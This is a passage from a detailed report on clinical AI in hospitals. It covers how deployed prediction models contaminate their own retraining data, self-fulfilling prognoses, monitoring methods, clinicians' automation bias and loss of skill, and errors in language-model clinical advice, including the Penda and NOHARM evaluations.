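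Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) estimated the size of the effect in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* by running simulations on data from about 130,000 intensive care patients in New York and Boston. For the retraining test, they split the Boston records into ten consecutive periods and trained a model on the first period to predict death. They simulated a hospital's use of the model in the second period by changing the recorded outcome to survival for a chosen share of the patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered records, set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process for the remaining periods.

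When the model's alerts prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Average specificity over all the retrainings was 0.48, compared with 0.60 for a model that had not influenced treatment, and it was 0.41 when alerts prevented half of the deaths. The study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, and HealthDay (2023) reports a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after retraining in that version.

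These losses are surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes, and prevented deaths may not explain all of them. The simulation also turned 1% of the correct low-risk predictions into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a reassuring score. If one patient in ten dies, preventing 5% of the correctly predicted deaths changes four or five outcomes per 1,000 patients, and so does turning 1% of the correctly identified survivors into deaths. Unexpected deaths among patients who looked healthy could well harm a model's performance more than a few missing deaths among the very ill. Performance also varied widely between periods, so the averages are more reliable than the drop after a single retraining.

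Vaid and colleagues also tested whether one model can spoil the training data for another. They simulated a hospital that uses a model to prevent acute kidney injury and later trains a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. If the hospital prevented half of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted, 185 of these deaths no longer appeared in the data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The new model's developer might never learn that the first model had affected the data.

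In a third simulation, the hospital used both models at once. Whenever staff acted on one model's prediction, the simulation treated the other model's prediction for that patient as out of date and therefore invalid. If staff acted on 10% of the correct alerts, about 1% of the 23,053 predictions became invalid. If they acted on 75%, more than half became invalid, and the share of kidney predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33. This probably overstates the damage, because giving fluids to protect a patient's kidneys does not make a forecast of death useless. The result still supports Vaid and colleagues' advice to recompute all of a patient's scores after any important change in treatment.

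The retraining problem can affect models that predict something doctors can still prevent. It mostly doesn't affect models that detect a disease already present, because later treatment cannot change whether an earlier X-ray showed pneumonia.

### Predictions that make themselves true

When a treatment is scarce or burdensome, doctors sometimes use a model's predictions to withhold it from patients with a poor prognosis, for whom it seems futile. If the treatment would have helped those patients, more of them die without it, and their deaths make the predictions look accurate.

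van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, illustrate this with radiotherapy at the end of life. A hospital wants to spare patients needless side effects, so it builds a model of six-month survival and treats only those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

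In an invented example, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 40 patients in the first group and 70 in the second were alive after six months. Under the new policy, only 20 patients in the first group survive that long, but 70 in the second still do because radiotherapy did not help patients with slow-growing tumours. Twenty more people die, and the AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

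A calibration check would reveal the problem here, since the model predicted 40% survival for the untreated group and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has changed no outcomes and was useless for that purpose. It is therefore strange to demand perfect calibration after deployment from a model that is supposed to prevent harm. Once the developer retrains the radiotherapy model, it will predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the check will no longer reveal the problem.

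Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad news depends on how the hospital uses the model and what it did before:

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
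| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

These results assume that the model divides patients into two groups and that the hospital previously treated all of them or none. Real hospitals treat some patients of every kind, so the table can't be used as a rule for interpreting monitoring reports. But it is enough to refute the common assumption that stable or rising accuracy means a model is safe.

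Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction more extreme. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from such patients and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0% for the next one. The hospital will not find out if ECMO has since improved, because it no longer tries it on these patients.

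Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with 31,269 intensive care stays. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor switches to palliative care, and the patient dies. They set the initial false positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model expects to die) at 20%, and it rose with repeated retraining while the AUROC stayed stable. In a comparison over the years covered by the data, a model updated yearly did better than one that was never updated when predictions did not influence outcomes. With the feedback loop, the model that was never updated did better, and retraining on the latest year alone, which helps a model adapt to a new record system, was among the worst choices.

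A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), calls this process error amplification. The term covers only wrong predictions that become labels. It excludes correct predictions that lead doctors to prevent the outcome, which need different remedies. In the paper, the threshold with the best initial score on a common accuracy measure gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate scored slightly lower at first, but the model's performance held up better over the following years.

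Most of these experiments assumed that every false prediction of death came true. That would require doctors to follow the model completely and every one of these patients to die as a result, so the size of the damage is a poor guide to real wards. In a more informative variation in the 2022 paper, only half of the errors came true, at random. The model deteriorated less than one that made half as many errors, all of which came true. This suggests that doctors who judge independently protect the data better than a stricter threshold does.

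### Evidence from working hospitals

The evidence on contaminated retraining and self-fulfilling predictions comes mostly from simulations and invented examples. The closest thing to a measurement in a live hospital is *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a 2025 conference poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict deterioration on its medical wards. The team surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, and estimated that roughly 10% of alerts had led staff to prevent a deterioration.

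They then simulated retraining at that rate. Each retraining lowered the AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Vaid and colleagues had found a 9.5% loss after one retraining with half that rate of prevention. The two teams used different models, patients and assumptions, and the Toronto estimate rests on 100 alerts and judgements about what would have happened without them. But only the Toronto team took its rate of prevention from practice, and its results suggest that performance declines slowly enough for a hospital to have time to notice.

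Other hospitals provide evidence that alerts change outcomes, which is the first step of the loop. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the University of California, San Diego introduced a sepsis model called COMPOSER. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have contributed. At two Duke hospitals, however, nurses ignored 86% of the alerts from an early warning score, and the alerts had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Duke's records should be nearly as good for retraining as if the score had never existed, but San Diego's may include many patients who would have died without the alerts. Amusa and colleagues found few papers that described any continuing monitoring, so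 nobody knows how common serious contamination is.

### Recording and modelling the treatment

The most obvious remedy is to record what clinicians did after each alert. In *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Eskenazi quotes Vaid's recommendation that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whose care a prediction has influenced. This takes work because a doctor who orders antibiotics an hour after an alert may have planned to do so anyway, and a click on "accept" does not show whether the alert changed the decision.

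When retraining a model, a developer with good records can add an input that marks patients whose doctors acted on an alert. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, models came to rely too much on this input and did worse on new patients. The developer can also drop those patients from the training data, but this removes many of the sickest patients, whom the model most needs to learn from. Neither method fully restored performance.

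Colacci and colleagues tried removing only the patients who had an alert and then stayed well, and report that this may help. But it could also make a retrained model greatly overestimate the risk of deterioration. In the worked example, 900 of the 1,000 flagged patients stayed well, and 700 of them would have done so without treatment. Removing all 900 leaves only the 100 flagged patients who deteriorated.

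A more ambitious remedy is a model that predicts the outcome under each treatment. For the flagged patients in the example, it would give a 30% risk without extra treatment and a 10% risk with it. Doctors would see the benefit of acting, and a successful treatment would no longer count as a prediction error. Lenert and colleagues recommended building treatments into prognostic models for this reason.

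One way to fit such a model is to weight patients by how unusual their treatment was. If doctors leave a quarter of similar patients untreated, each untreated patient counts four times, to represent themselves and three patients who were treated. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If doctors treated the patients who looked grey and sweaty, and nobody wrote that down, the untreated patients were healthier from the start and the estimate of 30% is too low. If doctors treated all 1,000 flagged patients, the records contain no untreated patients to weight. Balcarcel and colleagues note that the best data for these models come from randomised trials, which many hospitals lack.

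### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can create the missing comparison by hiding a random share of alerts. The software still computes and stores the score, but the doctor doesn't see the alert and treats the patient as usual. If the hospital hides 100 of the 1,000 alerts in the example, about 30 of those patients deteriorate, compared with about 10 in every 100 whose alerts were visible. The rate among patients with hidden alerts shows the model's true PPV, and the difference between the two rates shows how much the alerts help. The records of patients with hidden alerts are also safe for retraining.

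How many alerts a hospital has to hide depends mainly on the size of the effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a minimum for a related experiment that assigns predictions to cases at random. With s for the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d for their difference, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²).

N is only 31 for rates of 30% and 10%, but about 6,600 for rates of 10% and 9%. At these sizes the test detects the effect only about half the time, and reaching the usual standard of 80% takes roughly twice as many patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl also assume that the effect is the same for all kinds of patients. They point out that some effects are too small to detect with any number of cases a hospital could realistically collect.

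The formula raises an ethical problem because detecting a small benefit requires allowing more harm than detecting a large one. Hiding 31 alerts in the first case leads to about 6 preventable deteriorations, while hiding 6,600 in the second leads to about 66.

The objection to hiding alerts is that the hospital knows of a danger to a patient and deliberately keeps it from the doctor. Adam and colleagues add that clinicians would not accept randomised predictions in practice, because they would lose trust in a model that treated two similar patients differently. Balcarcel and colleagues concede that trials of prognostic models are often costly, complicated or unethical, and that a model may be out of date before its trial ends.

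They reply that introducing a model everywhere without a trial presumes that it carries no risk. The Duke alerts brought no measurable benefit and interrupted nurses many thousands of times, so patients without them would have lost little. The objection is weaker still when help is scarce. Duke also had a model for readmissions, and staff could offer help to only about a quarter of the patients it flagged. When most flagged patients go without help anyway, choosing at random among similar patients doesn't reduce the help they receive as a group.

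This reply is convincing for a new model that nobody has shown to be beneficial. It is much weaker once a good trial has shown that the alerts save lives, and hiding them only to keep the training data clean would then be hard to defend. Hospitals can reduce the harm by hiding alerts only for patients just above the threshold, who have the least to gain, but they then learn little about the patients at highest risk. They can also randomise whole wards or hospitals, so that no doctor sees alerts for some patients but has them hidden for others. This tests whether the model helps, but it requires many wards and has to be repeated if the model changes much.

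### Monitoring with the patients who went untreated

Jean Feng, a statistician at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues there and at the FDA have developed methods for monitoring models that influence treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) starts with the patients who received only standard care, whose outcomes the model did not change. The model's overall error rate in this group is misleading, because the patients doctors leave without further treatment are mostly low-risk. The method therefore checks whether the rate of bad outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk changes over time.

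This works if the doctors' choice of whom to treat depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts. It also works if doctors use unrecorded signs to pick out the sicker patients, as long as the effect of that selection stays constant. Suppose that, because of this selection, only 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% deteriorate. If selection keeps lowering the rate by ten points, a rise from 20% to 25% still reflects a real change in risk. But if doctors become better at picking out the sicker patients, or start to trust the model more, the effect of selection may change and cause a false alarm or hide a real change.

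Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records from many hospitals. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version of the model that was not updated, while a continually retrained version remained well calibrated. Their simulations showed that the method cannot detect a decline quickly when doctors trust a model too much. Doctors then treat almost everyone the model flags, and no statistical adjustment can make up for the lack of data on untreated patients.

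In the 2023 study of hospital readmissions, Feng and colleagues tested whether randomised treatment would speed up detection. They simulated a sudden rise in patients' risk and compared methods that tracked overall predictive values, predictive values within subgroups, or overconfident predictions in any subgroup. They ran each method once on data in which clinicians mostly followed the model and once on data with randomised treatment. A naive method that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when risk rose for all patients, partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios.

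Looking for overconfident predictions worked best among the methods that allowed for treatment, and randomisation barely improved it. Randomisation helped the other two methods when the change affected patients who had a follow-up appointment, but delayed detection when the change affected patients who did not. A hospital may therefore be able to monitor this kind of model without withholding anything from patients. It would still have to assume that its records explain the doctors' choices, which it cannot check from those records. The method can also raise an alarm over a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

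## How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Most decision support systems leave the final decision to a clinician, who is supposed to notice when the system is wrong. According to Sánchez, the most commonly proposed safeguards are mandatory human oversight and explanations of the model's output. But a clinician may accept wrong advice, dismiss correct advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Experiments have measured all three failures, mostly with written cases and simulated patients.

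### Accepting wrong advice

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Michigan, and colleagues published a randomised experiment on automation bias in *JAMA*. *The Hospitalist* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part online. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases alone, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

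Three of the six model-assisted cases used deliberately biased models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

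Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Jabbour and colleagues had expected clinicians to notice when the heat maps highlighted the wrong areas and to disregard the prediction, but the heat maps made little difference. Most of the loss of accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

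A model can therefore help on average and still seriously harm some patients. Suppose a model without heat maps behaves like the standard one for 90% of patients and like the biased one for the other 10%. Average accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, while accuracy for the second group falls by 11.3 points. Average accuracy would fall only if the second group exceeded about 20% of patients. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could easily conclude, wrongly, that its clinicians were catching the model's errors.

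The experiment had no real patients, and its participants were younger than average, so its exact figures may not apply on a hospital ward. But an earlier experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. According to Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real systems make far fewer errors, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often they are in practice.

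Clinicians defer to human experts as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

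Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Physicians in the comparison group received correct advice on every case, and that help may explain part of the difference between the groups. The trial shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but it can't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

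In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses and others without it. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses. They included the correct one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it.

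When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it agreed with it 56% of the time, but doctors who could not see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 39% of the time. Difficult cases evidently mislead doctors and software in similar ways, so counting every shared error as automation bias would exaggerate the problem. The 17-point gap was not statistically significant in this small study, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant.

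Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied when doctors change their minds. They built CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they recorded their own answer, read CORA's, rated whether each citation supported it, and gave a final answer.

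Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Their willingness to change depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
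| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were quite good at rejecting errors with no apparent support but poor at rejecting those that came with a plausible source. However, the second row is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have judged the citations more generously, so their doubt may have caused part of the effect.

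There is also evidence that some doctors resist wrong advice well. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers. Wrong answers with fluent explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. In Xu's interpretation, experts can check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence. The mammography experiment also found that experience helps, but even its most experienced radiologists lost much of their accuracy.

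### Explanations as a safeguard

The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment could not show clinicians what the model had inferred from the highlighted area. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 literature review, reports a similar result for brain scans. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a map of the regions that influenced the predictions raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

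Clinicians may find advice easier to check when its reasoning is written out. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each and tested three formats of GPT-4 advice against no advice. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 points. The other two formats, a single diagnosis with little or no explanation and a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, produced smaller gains that could have been due to chance.

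When GPT-4 gave a list of possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With the other two formats, they followed wrong diagnoses in only 25% to 31% of cases. This is surprising because a list of alternatives is supposed to keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, and on different ones in each format, so some of the difference may come from the cases rather than the format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

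*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers. The results were too uncertain to show how strong that influence was. Explanations can make good advice more useful, but these experiments give little reason to rely on them to help physicians notice errors.

### Dismissing correct advice

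Clinicians also reject advice that would have helped them. In the CORA experiment, physicians kept their own wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA was right. Sánchez reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test these explanations.

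The main concern with automatic alerts is alert fatigue. A high override rate can be a symptom of it, but clinicians may also dismiss most alerts because they read them carefully and the alerts are bad. Nurses at Duke ignored 86% of early warning alerts, and either explanation could apply.

Let m be the share of true alerts that clinicians dismiss, and let c be the share of false alerts that they dismiss. Then

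override rate = PPV × m + (1 − PPV) × c.

In an external validation that Sánchez reviews, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had a positive predictive value of 12%, meaning that 12% of its alerts were true. A clinician who accepted every true alert and dismissed every false one would therefore override 88% of alerts. An exhausted clinician who dismissed 88% of alerts at random would have the same override rate, but would on average act on only one or two of the 12 true alerts in every 100.

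To tell these readers apart, a hospital has to find out what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed. It can review a sample of charts, and clinicians' comments on their overrides may also help. It could also check whether the same clinicians override more often on days with many alerts, which would point to fatigue. Telling clinicians to pay more attention is unlikely to help much while seven out of eight alerts are false. Whichever explanation is right, the first remedy is to remove alerts that rarely lead to useful action.

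A low override rate isn't proof of good advice either, since clinicians who accept everything also produce one.

### Overlooking what the system does not flag

An override rate covers only the alerts that appeared. When a system misses a disease, the clinician has nothing to dismiss and may take the lack of a warning as reassurance. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

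In routine screening, the benefits can outweigh this effect. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse with AI. Radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but they found more overall.

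### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use decision support every day may also become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues reported the first direct evidence of this in 2025. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

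Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. All of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Other explanations remain possible because the study had no comparison group. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. The heavier workload alone may have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. The total also implies that more than half of the later examinations used AI, so the patients examined without it may have differed from the earlier group. However,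 the association persisted after statistical adjustment. The drop was larger at centres with higher initial detection rates, which could mean that good doctors had more skill to lose, but chance would produce the same pattern because a centre with an unusually good three months tends to return to its normal rate.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

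| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group became significantly worse at working alone. Pedersen and colleagues argue that the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients while the Norwegians had stopped. A loss of vigilance might disappear once doctors stop using AI.

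The Norwegian study does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a drop in detection rate from 28% to about 23%. AI had not improved their detection rate, so they may have mostly ignored it and had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a small loss. The evidence so far justifies periodically checking how clinicians perform without AI, but it does not show that AI generally erodes their skills.

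### Fewer errors reported

Clinicians have to disagree with a system to report that its advice is wrong, so deference could reduce the number of reports. In the CORA experiment, CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician's own first answer was also wrong in 44 of these and correct in the other 48. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of those 48 cases, which removed about a third of the potential reports and left 31 cases in which a physician still held the correct answer at the end and could have told the developer what was wrong.

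The missing reports would also disproportionately concern errors with a convincing citation, which are the ones the developer most needs to hear about. Physicians accepted most of these errors, but they usually rejected errors with no apparent support, so the developer would hear about those. A developer who judged CORA by complaints could conclude that its citations were working well.

None of this evidence measures actual reporting. In the study of rare blood diseases, physicians were more likely to rate the model's answer negatively when it was biased, so some users complain about answers that mislead others. Loss of skill could plausibly reduce reporting further, because a doctor who can no longer find an adenoma unaided will not report that the software missed it, but no experiment described here tested this.

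### Countermeasures

The simplest countermeasure is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the system's advice. In Xu's experiment, people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. But in the CORA experiment everyone answered first, and physicians still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one seemed to have support.

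In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared answering before the AI with answering after it, using 70 US clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first, and 85% when the AI answered first. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect differences much below ten points. For the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

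The trial doesn't show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good strategy, and the trial included no planted errors to test whether clinicians would catch them. Recording the clinician's answer first also helps a hospital learn about errors, because it captures every initial disagreement, including those in which the clinician later defers to the AI.

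The AI's answer also has to be independent of the clinician's. In a sample of cases from the trial, GPT-4's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had entered them first, and 3% of the time when GPT-4 answered first. A clinician who enters a wrong diagnosis may therefore see it repeated in the AI's list, which would look like confirmation. Software could avoid this by having the AI answer before it receives the clinician's diagnoses.

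A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, provides some support for showing clinicians how uncertain the advice is. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour that the researchers calculated from the ratings of three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

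The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error. They may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted but miss one that they would have made themselves. A green light could then make physicians trust the wrong advice more.

The evidence for training is weaker. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but wrong advice still affected them. Everyone in that trial had taken the course, so nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have done worse. These trials also did not test more specific warnings, for example that a model overestimates the risk of pneumonia in patients over 80. A doctor could use such a warning at the bedside, but a hospital can give it only after someone has found the fault.

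## Errors in advice written by language models

If a model estimates the probability of pneumonia for every patient, a hospital can count its errors, compare age groups, and discover, for example, that it overestimates the probability in patients over 80. A language model writes different advice for each patient, and an error in one text may never recur in the same form.

### How written advice goes wrong

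The best-known fault of language models is hallucination, in which the model invents a fact. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 at Penda Health, a Kenyan network of primary care clinics whose staff use AI Consult. The physicians found hallucinations in 50 visits (3.4%), mostly wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names. Actively harmful recommendations were more common, appearing in 115 visits (7.8%), so at least 65 visits had harmful advice without any hallucination. The guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, so advice can evidently follow the guidelines on the whole and still contain a harmful recommendation.

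A model can also leave out a step that the patient needs, such as a blood test. A doctor who doubts a drug name can look it up, but nothing on the screen shows that a test is missing.

Some bad advice comes from missing context, because the model receives only what someone has typed into the record. It may also lack information about the clinic. Penda had to adjust AI Consult so that it would not recommend tests that Penda's clinics could not do. More context does not prevent all bad advice. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that commented on health workers' care plans at two Nigerian clinics. Its comments improved when they gave it the symptoms that a physician had noted for the same patient, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's.

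A risk score gives the same number whenever the inputs are the same, but a language model's advice may change because a clinician phrased the notes differently or added an irrelevant detail. The advice can also differ when the question is identical, since these models usually generate text partly at random.

The advice can also change when nobody at the hospital has changed the software. Many products send the patient's details to a model that another company runs on its own servers. If that company replaces the model, all later answers come from a system the hospital has never tested, and the screen looks the same. AI Consult depends on OpenAI's models in this way, and Penda designed it to switch easily to a different model.

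### Disagreement over what counts as an error

Written advice often has no single correct answer to check it against. Two doctors may choose different antibiotics and both be right, and a patient may recover despite bad advice. Evaluators therefore ask physicians, who often disagree, to judge the advice or the resulting care.

A common measure of agreement is kappa (κ), which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

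κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, pairs of physicians independently graded 1,387 Penda visits after detailed training. Their κ was 0.22 on whether the treatment contained a clinically meaningful error and 0.23 for the diagnosis. If they would have agreed on half the visits by chance, a κ of 0.22 means that they agreed on 61%.

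Narrower questions do not always prevent disagreement over the correct labels. MedSafe-Dx, a test by the software company Cortico Health, covers only whether a patient needs prompt attention. The company's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* reports that the test's old labels differed from a reference standard on 37 of 142 decided cases, so the company replaced them.

### The NOHARM benchmark

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes the most detailed attempt so far to measure harmful advice. The researchers, mainly from Stanford and Harvard, selected 100 cases in ten specialties from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details to protect the patients. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians helped reduce these to 4,249 distinct options, or about 42 per case.

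Three physicians then rated every option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means good advice should include the action, 3 or less means it should not, and anything between is a matter of judgement. Leaving out a necessary action is an error of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. The ratings for clearly appropriate and inappropriate actions fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time, much better agreement than the Penda physicians reached on whole visits.

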